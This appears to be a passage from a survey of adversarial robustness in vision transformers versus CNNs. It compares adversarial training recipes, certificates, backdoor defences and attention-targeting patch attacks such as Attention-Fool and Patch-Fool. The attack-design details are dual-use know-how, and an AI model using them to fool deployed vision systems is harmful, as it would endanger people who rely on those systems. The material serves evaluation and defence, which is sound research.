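Abad and colleagues warn that relying on the quirks of one architecture can put an "expiration date" on a defence. They assume that architectures will keep changing and that a defence tied to one architecture will stop working when that architecture goes out of use. They conclude that researchers should design defences at a higher level of abstraction, without assumptions about particular layers. The reasoning applies to transformers as much as to ResNets, since a defence that depends on attention would fail on a successor without it.

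Defences that don't depend on the architecture also have practical advantages. A defender with only black-box access to a rented model can't read its attention maps or rotate its weights, and a company that runs several kinds of network would rather maintain one defence than several.

Some defences already aim at this kind of generality. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) present PARDEF in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*. It transforms and encodes the stored weights of both convolutional and linear layers, treating a linear layer as a convolution whose window is one position wide. However, "generalized" in the title refers mainly to kinds of attack: changes to a few weights, small changes to many, and coordinated changes to whole channels or layers. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes a backdoor defence that works without access to the model's parameters,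 and calls it "inherently model-agnostic" for that reason.

A defence that needs no access to the layers can run on any network, but it may still work better on some than on others. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *ArcGen* about detectors that learn to recognise backdoored models from their outputs. Those outputs also carry information about the architecture, so a detector can do badly on architectures that were missing from its training. Yang and colleagues add a processing step to reduce the architecture's influence on the detector.

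Abad and colleagues accept that very general methods can be less effective, and that a defence tailored to one application is often more reliable. The argument that a defence expires with its architecture also depends on how long the architecture lasts. The transformer has been in use for nine years, and a defence that protected it for half that time would have been worth building even if the defence then became obsolete.

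### Retune and test existing defences first

The case for retuning existing defences rests on a flaw in many comparisons. Researchers who compare a transformer with a CNN often change the training recipe, the data or the model size at the same time, and any of these can affect robustness. An apparent weakness of transformers may therefore have a cause other than the architecture. If better settings would remove the weakness, a new defence is wasted effort. On this view, researchers should retune existing defences and compare them fairly before inventing new ones.

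According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues studied evasion in 2021 by comparing a small ViT with a ResNet-50 of similar capacity, using the same training settings for both. They concluded that earlier claims that transformers resist adversarial inputs better came from mismatched experiments. But they credited self-attention itself with the transformer's better handling of unusual images that no attacker had optimised.

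Two recent papers support parts of this argument, but not the strong claim that architecture hardly matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for using one set of training hyperparameters for every model, and instead optimises the settings of each configuration. But it treats architecture as one of the choices that matter, alongside pre-training and the training objective. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise ranks data quality, training objectives and architecture above raw scale.

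Mismatched comparisons are still easy to find. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four image classifiers that went through adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to raise the model's error. The ResNet had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser from the other three, which trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with stronger augmentation (random alteration of the training images). One of those three, the CNN ConvNeXt-L, has more than twice as many parameters as the ViT. The paper discloses the different recipes and is mainly about human perception, but readers can't use its four models to rank architectures. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the ViTs trained for a fixed 300 epochs, whereas the length of the CNNs' training depended on their loss (a measure of error) on clean validation images. The two groups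 also had different image preprocessing.

Retuning also takes a lot of compute for an LLM if it means training the model again, and someone can always defend a failed method by asking for one more round of tuning. A fair test therefore needs a tuning budget that is fixed in advance and equal for every network.

### Where the views are compatible

Many researchers hold more than one of these views. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a paper on adversarial patches, calls for both ViT-specific strategies and architecture-agnostic defences in the same passage. Abad and colleagues recommend combining general defences with methods specific to a domain or pipeline. Two of those colleagues, Marina Krček and Stjepan Picek, also co-wrote the paper by Karayalçin and colleagues that calls ViT-specific defences necessary.

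A defence can also have a general aim but an architecture-specific implementation. Limiting how much a network's output changes when its input changes is a sensible aim for any architecture, but it may take a different method in an attention layer than in a convolution. Researchers can also retune old defences first and then design new ones for whatever weaknesses remain. The disagreement is over how much weakness will remain after retuning, and whether it will justify defences that work on only one kind of network.

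### Five questions that divide them

The answers to five questions would help to settle that disagreement. The table lists findings that would favour each view.

| Question | Favours transformer-specific defences | Favours architecture-neutral defences | Favours retuning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does robustness differ once training is matched? | A gap remains, and replacing attention removes it | One defence helps both kinds of network about equally | The gap disappears |
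| Do attacks built for CNNs measure transformers fairly? | Attacks on attention find failures that well-tuned general attacks miss | Defences rank the same on both networks under every attack | Retuned general attacks find the same failures as specialised ones |
| Do proofs of robustness carry over? | Useful certificates require a redesigned attention layer | A method that ignores the layers certifies both networks about equally well | Training for certification gives standard transformers useful certificates |
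| Why do backdoor defences fail on transformers? | They still fail after equal tuning, at a step that assumes convolution | Defences that never examine the layers succeed on both networks | New settings make the old defences work |
| Do transformers amplify hardware faults in ways of their own? | The same fault does more damage because of a feature that only transformers have | The same mechanism operates in CNNs, and one protection works for both | A different training recipe removes the amplification |

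"Matched" training can mean giving both networks the same settings, as Bai and colleagues did, or looking for good settings for each model separately, as in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. Identical settings may suit one network better, while separate tuning means the networks differ in more than architecture. A result that holds under both methods would be more convincing, but a remaining gap still wouldn't show that attention caused it. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that comparisons of this kind are largely empirical and don't analyse what attention does during adversarial training. To attribute the gap to attention, researchers would need to change attention while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

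A fair comparison requires equal effort in attacking the transformer and the CNN, because robust accuracy measured with a given attack is only an upper bound on the true figure. If an attack developed on CNNs searches a transformer badly, the transformer will look safer than it is. If a researcher designs an attack specially for attention but uses an off-the-shelf one on the CNN, the transformer will look worse by comparison. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a long pattern of defences that seemed to work until somebody used a stronger attack, or just a better-tuned one. AutoAttack, a standard test suite used in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, reduces the dependence on any one attack by combining several black-box and white-box attacks.

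The mathematical difference between the layers is clearest in proofs of robustness. Many of these proofs, called certificates, use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move relative to the input. Brau and colleagues explain that every standard layer of a feed-forward network has such a constant except attention. Attention's scores multiply the input by itself, so its sensitivity can grow with the size of the input, much as the slope of x² grows with x. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) specifies that attention lacks a Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values are limited, so an image model may still have one, but it could be too large to be useful.

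Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews attention layers that score tokens by distance or scaled cosine similarity instead of the usual dot product. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention altogether with an operation that shifts some of the channels. Its success would be hard to count as evidence for transformer-specific defences, because the certified network would no longer have the layer that distinguishes transformers. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, treats the whole network as a black box. It is therefore a good test of the case for architecture-neutral defences, provided that researchers compare the size of its certificates and the computation they require across architectures.

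Abad and colleagues offer two explanations for their backdoor results. They attribute one defence's uneven performance to "CNN-specific tuning", which suggests that new settings might help. They also say that ViTs require strategies that exploit global patterns in the image, which is closer to the position of Karayalçin and colleagues. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to retune each defence on ViTs as thoroughly as its inventors tuned it on CNNs, then find the step at which any remaining failures occur. The researcher would also have to control for pre-training, because a defence may behave differently on a fine-tuned model than on one trained from scratch, whatever the architecture.

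The dispute over hardware faults is partly about whether outliers are specific to transformers. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that they are not. The paper describes massive activations, a handful of values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, in a ResNet and in a simple fully connected network with residual connections. Massive activations are not quite the same as Liu and Chen's outlier channels, but either would multiply an error in a weight. If both occur widely, a defence designed around outliers in LLMs could also work on other architectures.

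Training might also prevent outliers from forming. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work that links outliers to normalisation and the choice of optimiser. But they also associate massive activations with resistance to evasion, so training that removed these activations might protect a model against bit flips but weaken it against altered inputs. Rotated Robustness avoids this trade-off in principle, because it leaves each layer's function unchanged apart from rounding.

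## Small input perturbations and adversarial training

Several research groups have tested whether ViTs or CNNs are harder to fool with small changes to an image, so this attack is a good first test of the three views. The groups reached opposite conclusions, largely because they used attacks of different strengths and trained their models differently.

### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, which looks for weights θ that solve a min-max problem:

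min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and the loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the change δ that raises the loss most from the set S of permitted changes. In the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the altered images. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

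On ImageNet, the usual limit lets each colour value change by at most 4/255 of its range. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a value of 128 can move to between 124 and 132. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may alter all of them.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradients for a set number of steps. More steps make the attack stronger but take more compute, so researchers often train with one to three steps and test with 100 (written PGD-100) or with AutoAttack.

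Without adversarial training, neither CNNs nor transformers withstand attacks at the usual perturbation limit of 4/255. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack at this limit on a ResNet-50 and a small ViT with ordinary training, and the accuracy of both fell to 0%.

### Why early studies favoured ViTs

The first comparisons used much smaller changes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested publicly available models that had been tuned separately by their designers. When colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.001, a small ViT kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and no CNN kept more than 22%. At a limit of 0.01, still below 4/255, no model kept more than 0.1%.

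A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one colour level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding would erase it if the attacker had to save the altered image in that format. The early lead is therefore better evidence about how the networks process images than about their safety in use.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern. With a perturbation limit of 0.3/255, PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 86.3% of images and ViT-B/16, a mid-sized ViT, on 63.6%. By 3/255 it fooled every model on more than 99%. At the smallest limit, 0.1/255, the order sometimes reversed, and a large ViT trained only on ImageNet did worse than ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues acknowledged that causes other than architecture are nearly impossible to rule out with public models.

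Shao and colleagues attributed the ViTs' lead to their lower reliance on high-frequency detail, such as edges and fine texture. To test this, they split each PGD perturbation into frequency bands and added only one band to the image. With only the high-frequency part, at a limit of 0.01, ViT-B/16 had 33.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 had 3.3%. With only the low-frequency part, which affects broad areas of light and dark, the ResNet was slightly ahead, at 59.0% to 55.8%. A hybrid that feeds a CNN's output into the same ViT had higher clean accuracy than the plain ViT (84.0% against 75.7%), but high-frequency perturbations reduced its accuracy to 7.3%.

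Benz and colleagues suggested another cause: a CNN responds to a pattern wherever it appears in the image. They trained small networks to tell a single vertical stripe from a single horizontal one. The perturbations that fooled the CNN filled the picture with stripes, while those that fooled a fully connected network had one stripe in the centre. The experiment used only two training images, so it illustrates the idea but can't show how much it matters on ImageNet, and they call the link vague themselves.

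Neither explanation depends on attention, and several of Shao and colleagues' results count against attention as the cause. MLP-Mixer, which has no self-attention, kept 34.5% at the 0.001 limit, well above every CNN. Swin, which restricts self-attention to local windows, kept 7.9%, less than a small ResNet-18. Training also made a large difference. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well when shifted slightly, kept 59.8%, compared with 39.8% for the standard ViT-B/16.

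### Attacks that suit one network better

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) accepted that CNNs and ViTs rely on different frequencies but questioned whether this makes ViTs safer. Popular attacks mostly add high-frequency noise, which CNNs handle worst. Kim and colleagues therefore built an attack that could alter an image's pixels, the magnitude (strength) of its frequency components or their phase (the position of their peaks). They compared attacks by how much each degraded the image, because a single pixel limit would not compare all three fairly.

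When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers did as well as the ResNets or better against pixel changes, but worse against changes to magnitude or phase. Phase attacks on ViTs mainly disturbed low frequencies. An exception was DeiT-S, a small ViT trained partly to imitate a CNN, which behaved more like a ResNet. These results support the high-frequency explanation of what each network relies on, but not the conclusion that ViTs are more robust in general.

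Attacking a ViT with perturbations built against a CNN similarly biases the results in the ViT's favour. In experiments by Benz and colleagues, perturbations built against ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 17.7% of images, while those built against ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 31.7%.

### Matching size and training

Bai and colleagues criticised mismatched comparisons, including some between a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and a ViT with about 86 million. They compared the ResNet-50 with a version of DeiT-S that has about 22 million parameters, and trained both networks for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 76.9% for the ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under attack with perturbations limited to 0.001, DeiT-S was still more accurate, but only by 22.1% to 17.8%.

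They then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S reached 35.50% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.41%. The gap closed when they changed the ResNet's activation function, the nonlinear function after each layer, from ReLU to GELU, which raised its accuracy to 35.51%. ReLU, commonly used in CNNs, turns negative numbers into zero and has a sharp corner at zero. GELU, usually used in transformers, follows a similar curve without the corner and so gives adversarial training smoother gradients.

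Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet and DeiT-S with different settings, although they call their setup "unified" and *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* repeats that the settings were the same. The ResNet used the optimiser SGD and no strong augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and three kinds of strong augmentation. AdamW made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse, and training DeiT-S with the CNN recipe cut its accuracy under PGD-100 by 8.4 points, to 31.9%. The two networks therefore tied when each had a recipe suited to it.

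RobustART (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built around 49 standard architectures, appeared to contradict this. Transformers ranked above MLP-Mixers and CNNs on adversarial inputs, even though all models were trained with the same number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and augmentation. However, the optimiser again differed, because SGD fails on transformers.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The RobustART ranking covers models with ordinary training and shows differences between them only under very small changes. In its medium-strength tests, which include ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, ViT-B/16 correctly classified fewer than 0.1% of images under every attack. When Bai and colleagues used ordinary training, the transformer also did better at a tiny limit. They found the tie after adversarial training, at a limit of 4/255.

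Small changes to the attack could also reverse the RobustART ranking. ViTs beat ResNets under AutoAttack but lost to them under a simpler one-step attack. DeiT beat ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

Identical settings also left the ViT poorly trained. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, against 76.3% for ResNet-50. When Tang and colleagues used a recipe designed for ViTs, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but its worst-case accuracy under the weakest attacks fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Part of the ViT's apparent advantage therefore came from the original training settings. With the new recipe, the ViT was still well ahead of a large Wide ResNet, which scored 9.6%.

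Other ingredients had effects that depended on the network or the attack:

- AdamW usually lowered robustness in ordinary ResNets, but raised the PGD accuracy of MobileNetV3, a lightweight CNN, from 11.4% to 21.6%.
- Stronger augmentation usually lowered worst-case adversarial accuracy, even though it helped with natural corruptions such as blur.
- Pre-training on a larger set of ordinary images lowered adversarial accuracy in RobustART and gave no clear benefit in the study by Shao and colleagues. Kim and colleagues found that it helped a ViT against larger distortions but not against the smallest.

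### Recipes for training ViTs adversarially

At first, adversarial training barely worked on ViTs. Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S scored only about 4% under PGD-5 when they trained it with both the attack and strong augmentation from the start. They concluded that the resulting images were too hard to learn from. Gradually increasing the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs raised the score to about 44%.

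Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, went further and removed all the strong augmentation that ViT recipes normally include to limit overfitting. The usual recipe blends pairs of images (MixUp), pastes part of one image into another (CutMix), applies random distortions (RandAugment) and blanks out rectangles (Random Erasing). Debenedetti and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of the four on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Using none of them and using only Random Erasing tied for the best robust accuracy, 3.84 points above the usual recipe.

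They also warmed up the attack, starting with small perturbations and increasing them to the full limit, and used greater weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. On the full ImageNet, the new recipe raised the AutoAttack accuracy of XCiT-S12, a small ViT variant, by 13.1 points, from 28.70% to about 41.8%. The GELU ResNet-50 scored 35.51%. The best of their models reached 47.60%.

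Debenedetti and colleagues also offer a reason for the gain. Limited compute restricts large-scale training to a few attack steps per image. Throughout training, these short attacks were more effective against a ViT trained with the light recipe than against the same ViT trained with the usual one, so the light recipe gave the network harder examples to learn from.

In their failed swap of training recipes, Bai and colleagues changed the optimiser and removed strong augmentation at the same time. Debenedetti and colleagues removed the augmentation but kept AdamW, and robustness rose. The optimiser is therefore the more likely cause of the earlier failure, although the two studies used different ViTs.

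Initial weights can also affect robustness. When Debenedetti and colleagues fine-tuned their models on four smaller datasets, those that started from weights trained with the light recipe were up to 5.5 points more robust than those that started from weights trained with the usual recipe. The pre-training was adversarial, so this result does not conflict with the mixed results for pre-training on unaltered images.

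The light recipe also improved ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, so its settings are useful beyond transformers. Adversarial training needed new settings for ViTs but no new principle. Together, these findings are good evidence for retuning existing defences first.

### Attacks that training did not cover

A network may resist the attack used in its training and still fail against another kind. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They tested each one under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits (the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes).

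CNNs did better than ViTs on the kind of attack used in training. Under AutoAttack, ResNet scored 45.4% and a ViT scored 38.0%. Under the ℓ1 attack, ResNet fell to 15.9% while the ViT scored 39.3%. The ViT classified 29.2% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 14.3% for ResNet.

Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to attention blocks, which they say encourage sparse weights, with most close to zero. Their mathematical argument concerns a linear classifier, so the link to attention rests mainly on the experiments, whose results are mixed. MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, neither of which has self-attention, both scored about 27.4% across all the attacks, close to the ViT. CvT, a transformer that includes convolutions, came last with 8.8%. Many transformer-style networks seem to share something that helps against unfamiliar attacks, but it may not be attention.

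### Standings on ImageNet

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In February 2025, its top 24 ImageNet models at a perturbation limit of 4/255 included ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, although the order may have changed since. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports results for both, plus a ViT and a ResNet, on a sample of 1,000 images.

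*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a wider comparison as part of a software toolkit for robust vision, using 5,000 test images and the same 4/255 limit. The table combines the two sets of AutoAttack results, but its columns are not directly comparable because the models were trained differently and tested on different samples.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions, approx.) | EasyRobust, 5,000 images | 2026 paper, 1,000 images |
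|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 25 | 34.9% | – |
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 22 | 39.2% | – |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 45 | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | CNN | 12 | 41.7% | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 | 43.0% | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | Transformer | 50 | 46.8% | – |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 88 | 47.4% | – |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 198 | – | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 | – | 62.3% |

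In *EasyRobust*, the five highest-scoring models are all transformers, and ViT-S/16 beats the similar-sized ResNet-50 by 4.3 points. But the CNNs were trained for 90 epochs with SGD and the transformers for 300 with AdamW, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone. Mao and colleagues also note that earlier work had linked poor adversarial training to two features of older CNNs, ReLU and batch normalisation, but a CNN can be built without either. Batch normalisation has to fit one set of statistics to both clean and altered images.

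ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are the best-matched pair in the table, with almost the same size and similar training. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images in the sample, so chance could account for at least part of the difference. ConvNeXt also uses GELU, layer normalisation and patch-based input, all taken from transformers, while Swin limits attention to local windows, much as a convolution does. The small gap suggests that a good CNN can match a good transformer, but it provides little evidence about a plain ViT with global attention.

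### A theory of adversarial training in ViTs

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* mathematically analyses what attention does during adversarial training. Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. The paper studies a much simplified ViT with one self-attention layer and a fixed linear output. One patch of each image carries a signal μ that identifies the class, and the other patches contain random noise.

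The outcome depends on τ, the largest permitted change to each patch. When τ is small compared with the signal strength ‖μ‖, attention learns to pick out the useful patch. At moderate values, the perturbations cancel this learning, so the attention weights stay nearly equal and the network behaves like a linear model that averages all the patches. At larger values, the error on new data becomes significant.

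In the first two cases, given a strong enough signal and enough training data, the probability of error on new attacked images is at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant, d is the length of a patch vector and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its value at τ = 0. A bound of one error in 100 million would then become one in 100.

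In this model, a ViT can become robust to moderate perturbations even though its attention has learned almost nothing. Attention helps mainly when perturbations are small, by learning faster and from weaker signals. Nobody yet knows whether 4/255 counts as small or moderate for a real ViT, because the proof assumes a very wide network, small random initial weights and artificial data. The paper's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet agree with the theory, but they don't compare attention with convolution at the scale of the models in the table.

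### How to isolate the effect of attention

Training recipe and model size have large effects. Changing the recipe moved XCiT-S12 by 13 points without altering its architecture, and ViT-B/16 differs by almost 7 points between the two columns of the table. In *EasyRobust*, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 adds 6 points, and moving from ViT-S to ViT-B adds about 4. The best-matched pairs differ much less, with almost no gap between DeiT-S and the GELU ResNet-50 and a 2-point gap between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

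Architecture does affect which frequencies a network relies on, and it may affect how well adversarial training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The choice of activation function made a 9-point difference for ResNet-50, but designers can use GELU in any network. None of these findings shows that attention makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust at the usual perturbation limit.

A decisive experiment would compare four versions of one network that differ only in how they mix information between positions: global attention, windowed attention, convolution or simple averaging. The patch embedding, feed-forward layers, normalisation, activation function and number of parameters would stay the same. Researchers would tune the optimiser, augmentation, attack warm-up and weight decay separately for each version, with an equal computing budget, and train each from several random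 starts. They would do this both with and without pre-training.

The tests would need to cover several perturbation sizes, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, and both high- and low-frequency changes. They would also need attacks designed for each version, since attention can produce misleading gradients that make a standard attack fail. If the version with global attention remained more robust across those tests, ViTs would have an advantage that CNNs could not copy by changing their training recipe. If the convolutional version were equally robust, defenders could choose between the two on accuracy and cost, and use the same form of adversarial training for both.

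## Adversarial patches and attacks on attention weights

Comparisons of adversarially trained ViTs and CNNs mostly use PGD and AutoAttack. Researchers developed these attacks when image classifiers were CNNs, so they may overstate a transformer's robustness. Adversarial patches are a good way to check this. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image where the attacker can set every pixel to any value, leaving the rest unchanged. It can look like a backdoor's patch-shaped trigger, but it works on a model whose training nobody has tampered with. Successful patches are usually visible, which Kim and colleagues consider a drawback for the attacker, but a visible sticker on a road sign can still work.

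A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. If it lines up with a ViT's grid, it fills exactly one of the 196 image tokens.

### Why standard attacks overlook attention weights

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that standard gradient attacks nearly ignore the attention weights and work mainly through the values. If A is the matrix of weights and V the matrix of values, a small change in the input changes the output by roughly

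(ΔA)V + A(ΔV)

In most layers of the ViTs measured, the gradient through the attention weights (the first term) was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values (the second). The difference was smaller in the last layers, where the first term was nearly half the second in some models. As a result, PGD treats the attention weights in most layers almost as constants.

One cause is the slope of softmax. If a token has attention weight p, a small increase in its score raises p by p(1−p) times that increase. The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999 or p = 0.001. The lower weight is plausible for a patch in a featureless corner of the image. Extrapolating from the slope there, raising the score by 6.9 would increase the weight to about 0.008. The weight actually increases to about 0.5, because the slope grows as the weight rises. An attack that uses only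 the local slope therefore has almost no information that the larger change is possible.

Lovisotto and colleagues studied a simplified layer with random inputs to find out when one token can capture most of the attention. The attack needed smaller changes when the query and key matrices had large weights, when the vectors were long, and when the inputs had a mean far from zero. In the last case, the queries and keys form separate clusters, so moving a single key towards the queries makes it the best match for nearly all of them. Trained ViTs seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which measures how much they can stretch a vector, was 0.8 at random initialisation and 61 after training.

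### What the attention-aware attack found

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term to the usual objective to raise the attention scores between the patch's key and the other tokens' queries. It uses the scores before softmax to avoid the small gradients where softmax is flat. One version targets only the [CLS] token's query.

They tested pre-trained models on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the [CLS] version of the attention term. "Momentum" is a general improvement to PGD that averages the search direction over several steps.

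| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD + attention term | PGD with momentum | Momentum + attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

These results support the argument, but a better general attack can also lower accuracy substantially. Momentum alone cut ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, nearly as far as the attention term did. With momentum already in use, the attention term still cut accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9% on the higher-resolution ViT-B, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the image, but it added little on the two DeiT models.

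DeiT-B has the same layer structure as ViT-B but a different training recipe, so architecture can't explain why it held up better. The singular values don't explain it either, because they were larger in DeiT-B, which should have made it easier to attack.

The comparison with ResNet-50 depends on where the patch is. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved it to the centre, the ResNet's accuracy under the momentum attack fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while most of the transformers changed much less. The 384-pixel DeiT-B was then more accurate than the ResNet, at 42.3%, although its patch covered a smaller share of the image.

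The attention term mattered most for DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a CNN into a transformer. On 100 images, the version with a ResNet-101 scored 54.4 in mean average precision, a standard measure for detectors, without an attack. A 64 by 64 patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut this to 31.8 when optimised with the standard objective, and to 2.1 when the attention term was added. The scoring excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch had suppressed the detection of objects elsewhere.

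### When ViTs do worse than CNNs

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also designed an attack around attention in *Patch-Fool*. It alters up to four of the image patches that receive the most attention, and a term in its objective favours changes that draw more attention to them. On 2,500 ImageNet images, altering one patch left DeiT-S with 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24.00%. For the ResNet, the attack chose the patch by the size of its gradients, which was more effective than choosing at random. Without the attention term, the larger models, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, had nearly equal accuracy under attack, at 22.1% and 22.6%. Adding the term lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%.

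The order reversed when the changes were weaker or more spread out:

| Change allowed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, any pixel values | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| One patch, each colour value by at most 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 0.05% of the image's pixels, all in one patch | 68.99% | 57.01% |
| 0.4% of the image's pixels, all in one patch | 16.63% | 26.52% |
| 0.4% of the image's pixels, anywhere | 6.77% | 0.36% |

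The last two rows allow the same number of altered pixels, but the ResNet is more robust when those pixels are concentrated and the ViT is more robust when they are scattered. Fu and colleagues conclude that which network looks more robust depends on the strength and density of the changes within a patch. This is consistent with the early studies that found ViTs more robust to tiny changes across the whole image.

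An attack designed around attention isn't necessarily strong. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Patch-Fool's attention term still suffers from small gradients because it uses the weights after softmax. When they added that term to their own momentum attack, with the patch location fixed, ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the same attack without any attention term. Their own method also depends on rescaling queries and keys so that different heads contribute comparably. Without that step, ViT-B kept 81.7% accuracy under the version that targets all queries, close to its accuracy on clean images. Similarly, when Fu and colleagues simply added their two objectives together, DeiT-B kept 63.5%. Testing a model with a poorly tuned attention-aware attack can therefore overstate its robustness far more than testing it with an ordinary one.

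### Dropping tokens to certify an answer

Defenders can also use the flexibility of attention. A ViT takes a set of tokens, so it can leave some out and process the rest. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses this to improve derandomised smoothing, an existing defence that classifies many copies of an image, each mostly hidden, and takes a vote.

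Each copy, called a column ablation, shows only a vertical strip b pixels wide and masks everything else. The strip can start at any horizontal position and wraps around the edge, so an image 224 pixels wide has 224 copies. The network classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the final prediction.

A patch can influence only the copies in which part of it is visible. For a square patch m pixels wide, the largest possible number is

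Δ = m + b − 1

The answer is certified if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ votes. The factor of 2 arises because each vote an attacker moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two.

With a 32-pixel patch, about 2% of the image, and 19-pixel strips, Δ is 50, so the lead must exceed 100. Suppose "dog" gets 150 votes, "wolf" gets 40 and other classes share the remaining 34. The lead is 110, so even if the attacker turned 50 dog votes into wolf votes, "dog" would still win by 100 to 90. If the original count were 140 to 50, the same attack would make "wolf" win by 100 to 90, so the defence could not certify "dog". The proof holds whatever the patch contains and however the attacker designed it, so an attention-aware attack can't break it if the patch is no larger than assumed.

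A CNN has to process the masked pixels too, because its convolutions run over the whole grid. Salman and colleagues instead added position information to each token, removed the tokens whose patches were fully masked, and ran attention on the rest. With 16-pixel patches, a 19-pixel strip touches two or three columns of the 14 by 14 token grid, leaving 28 or 42 of the 196 tokens. Dropping the others barely changes accuracy because the remaining tokens keep their positions.

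In one study, ViTs and ResNets were trained on column ablations and compared on ImageNet with the same smoothing settings. Certified accuracy here is the share of images whose predicted class is both correct and certified.

| Network | Strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
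| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
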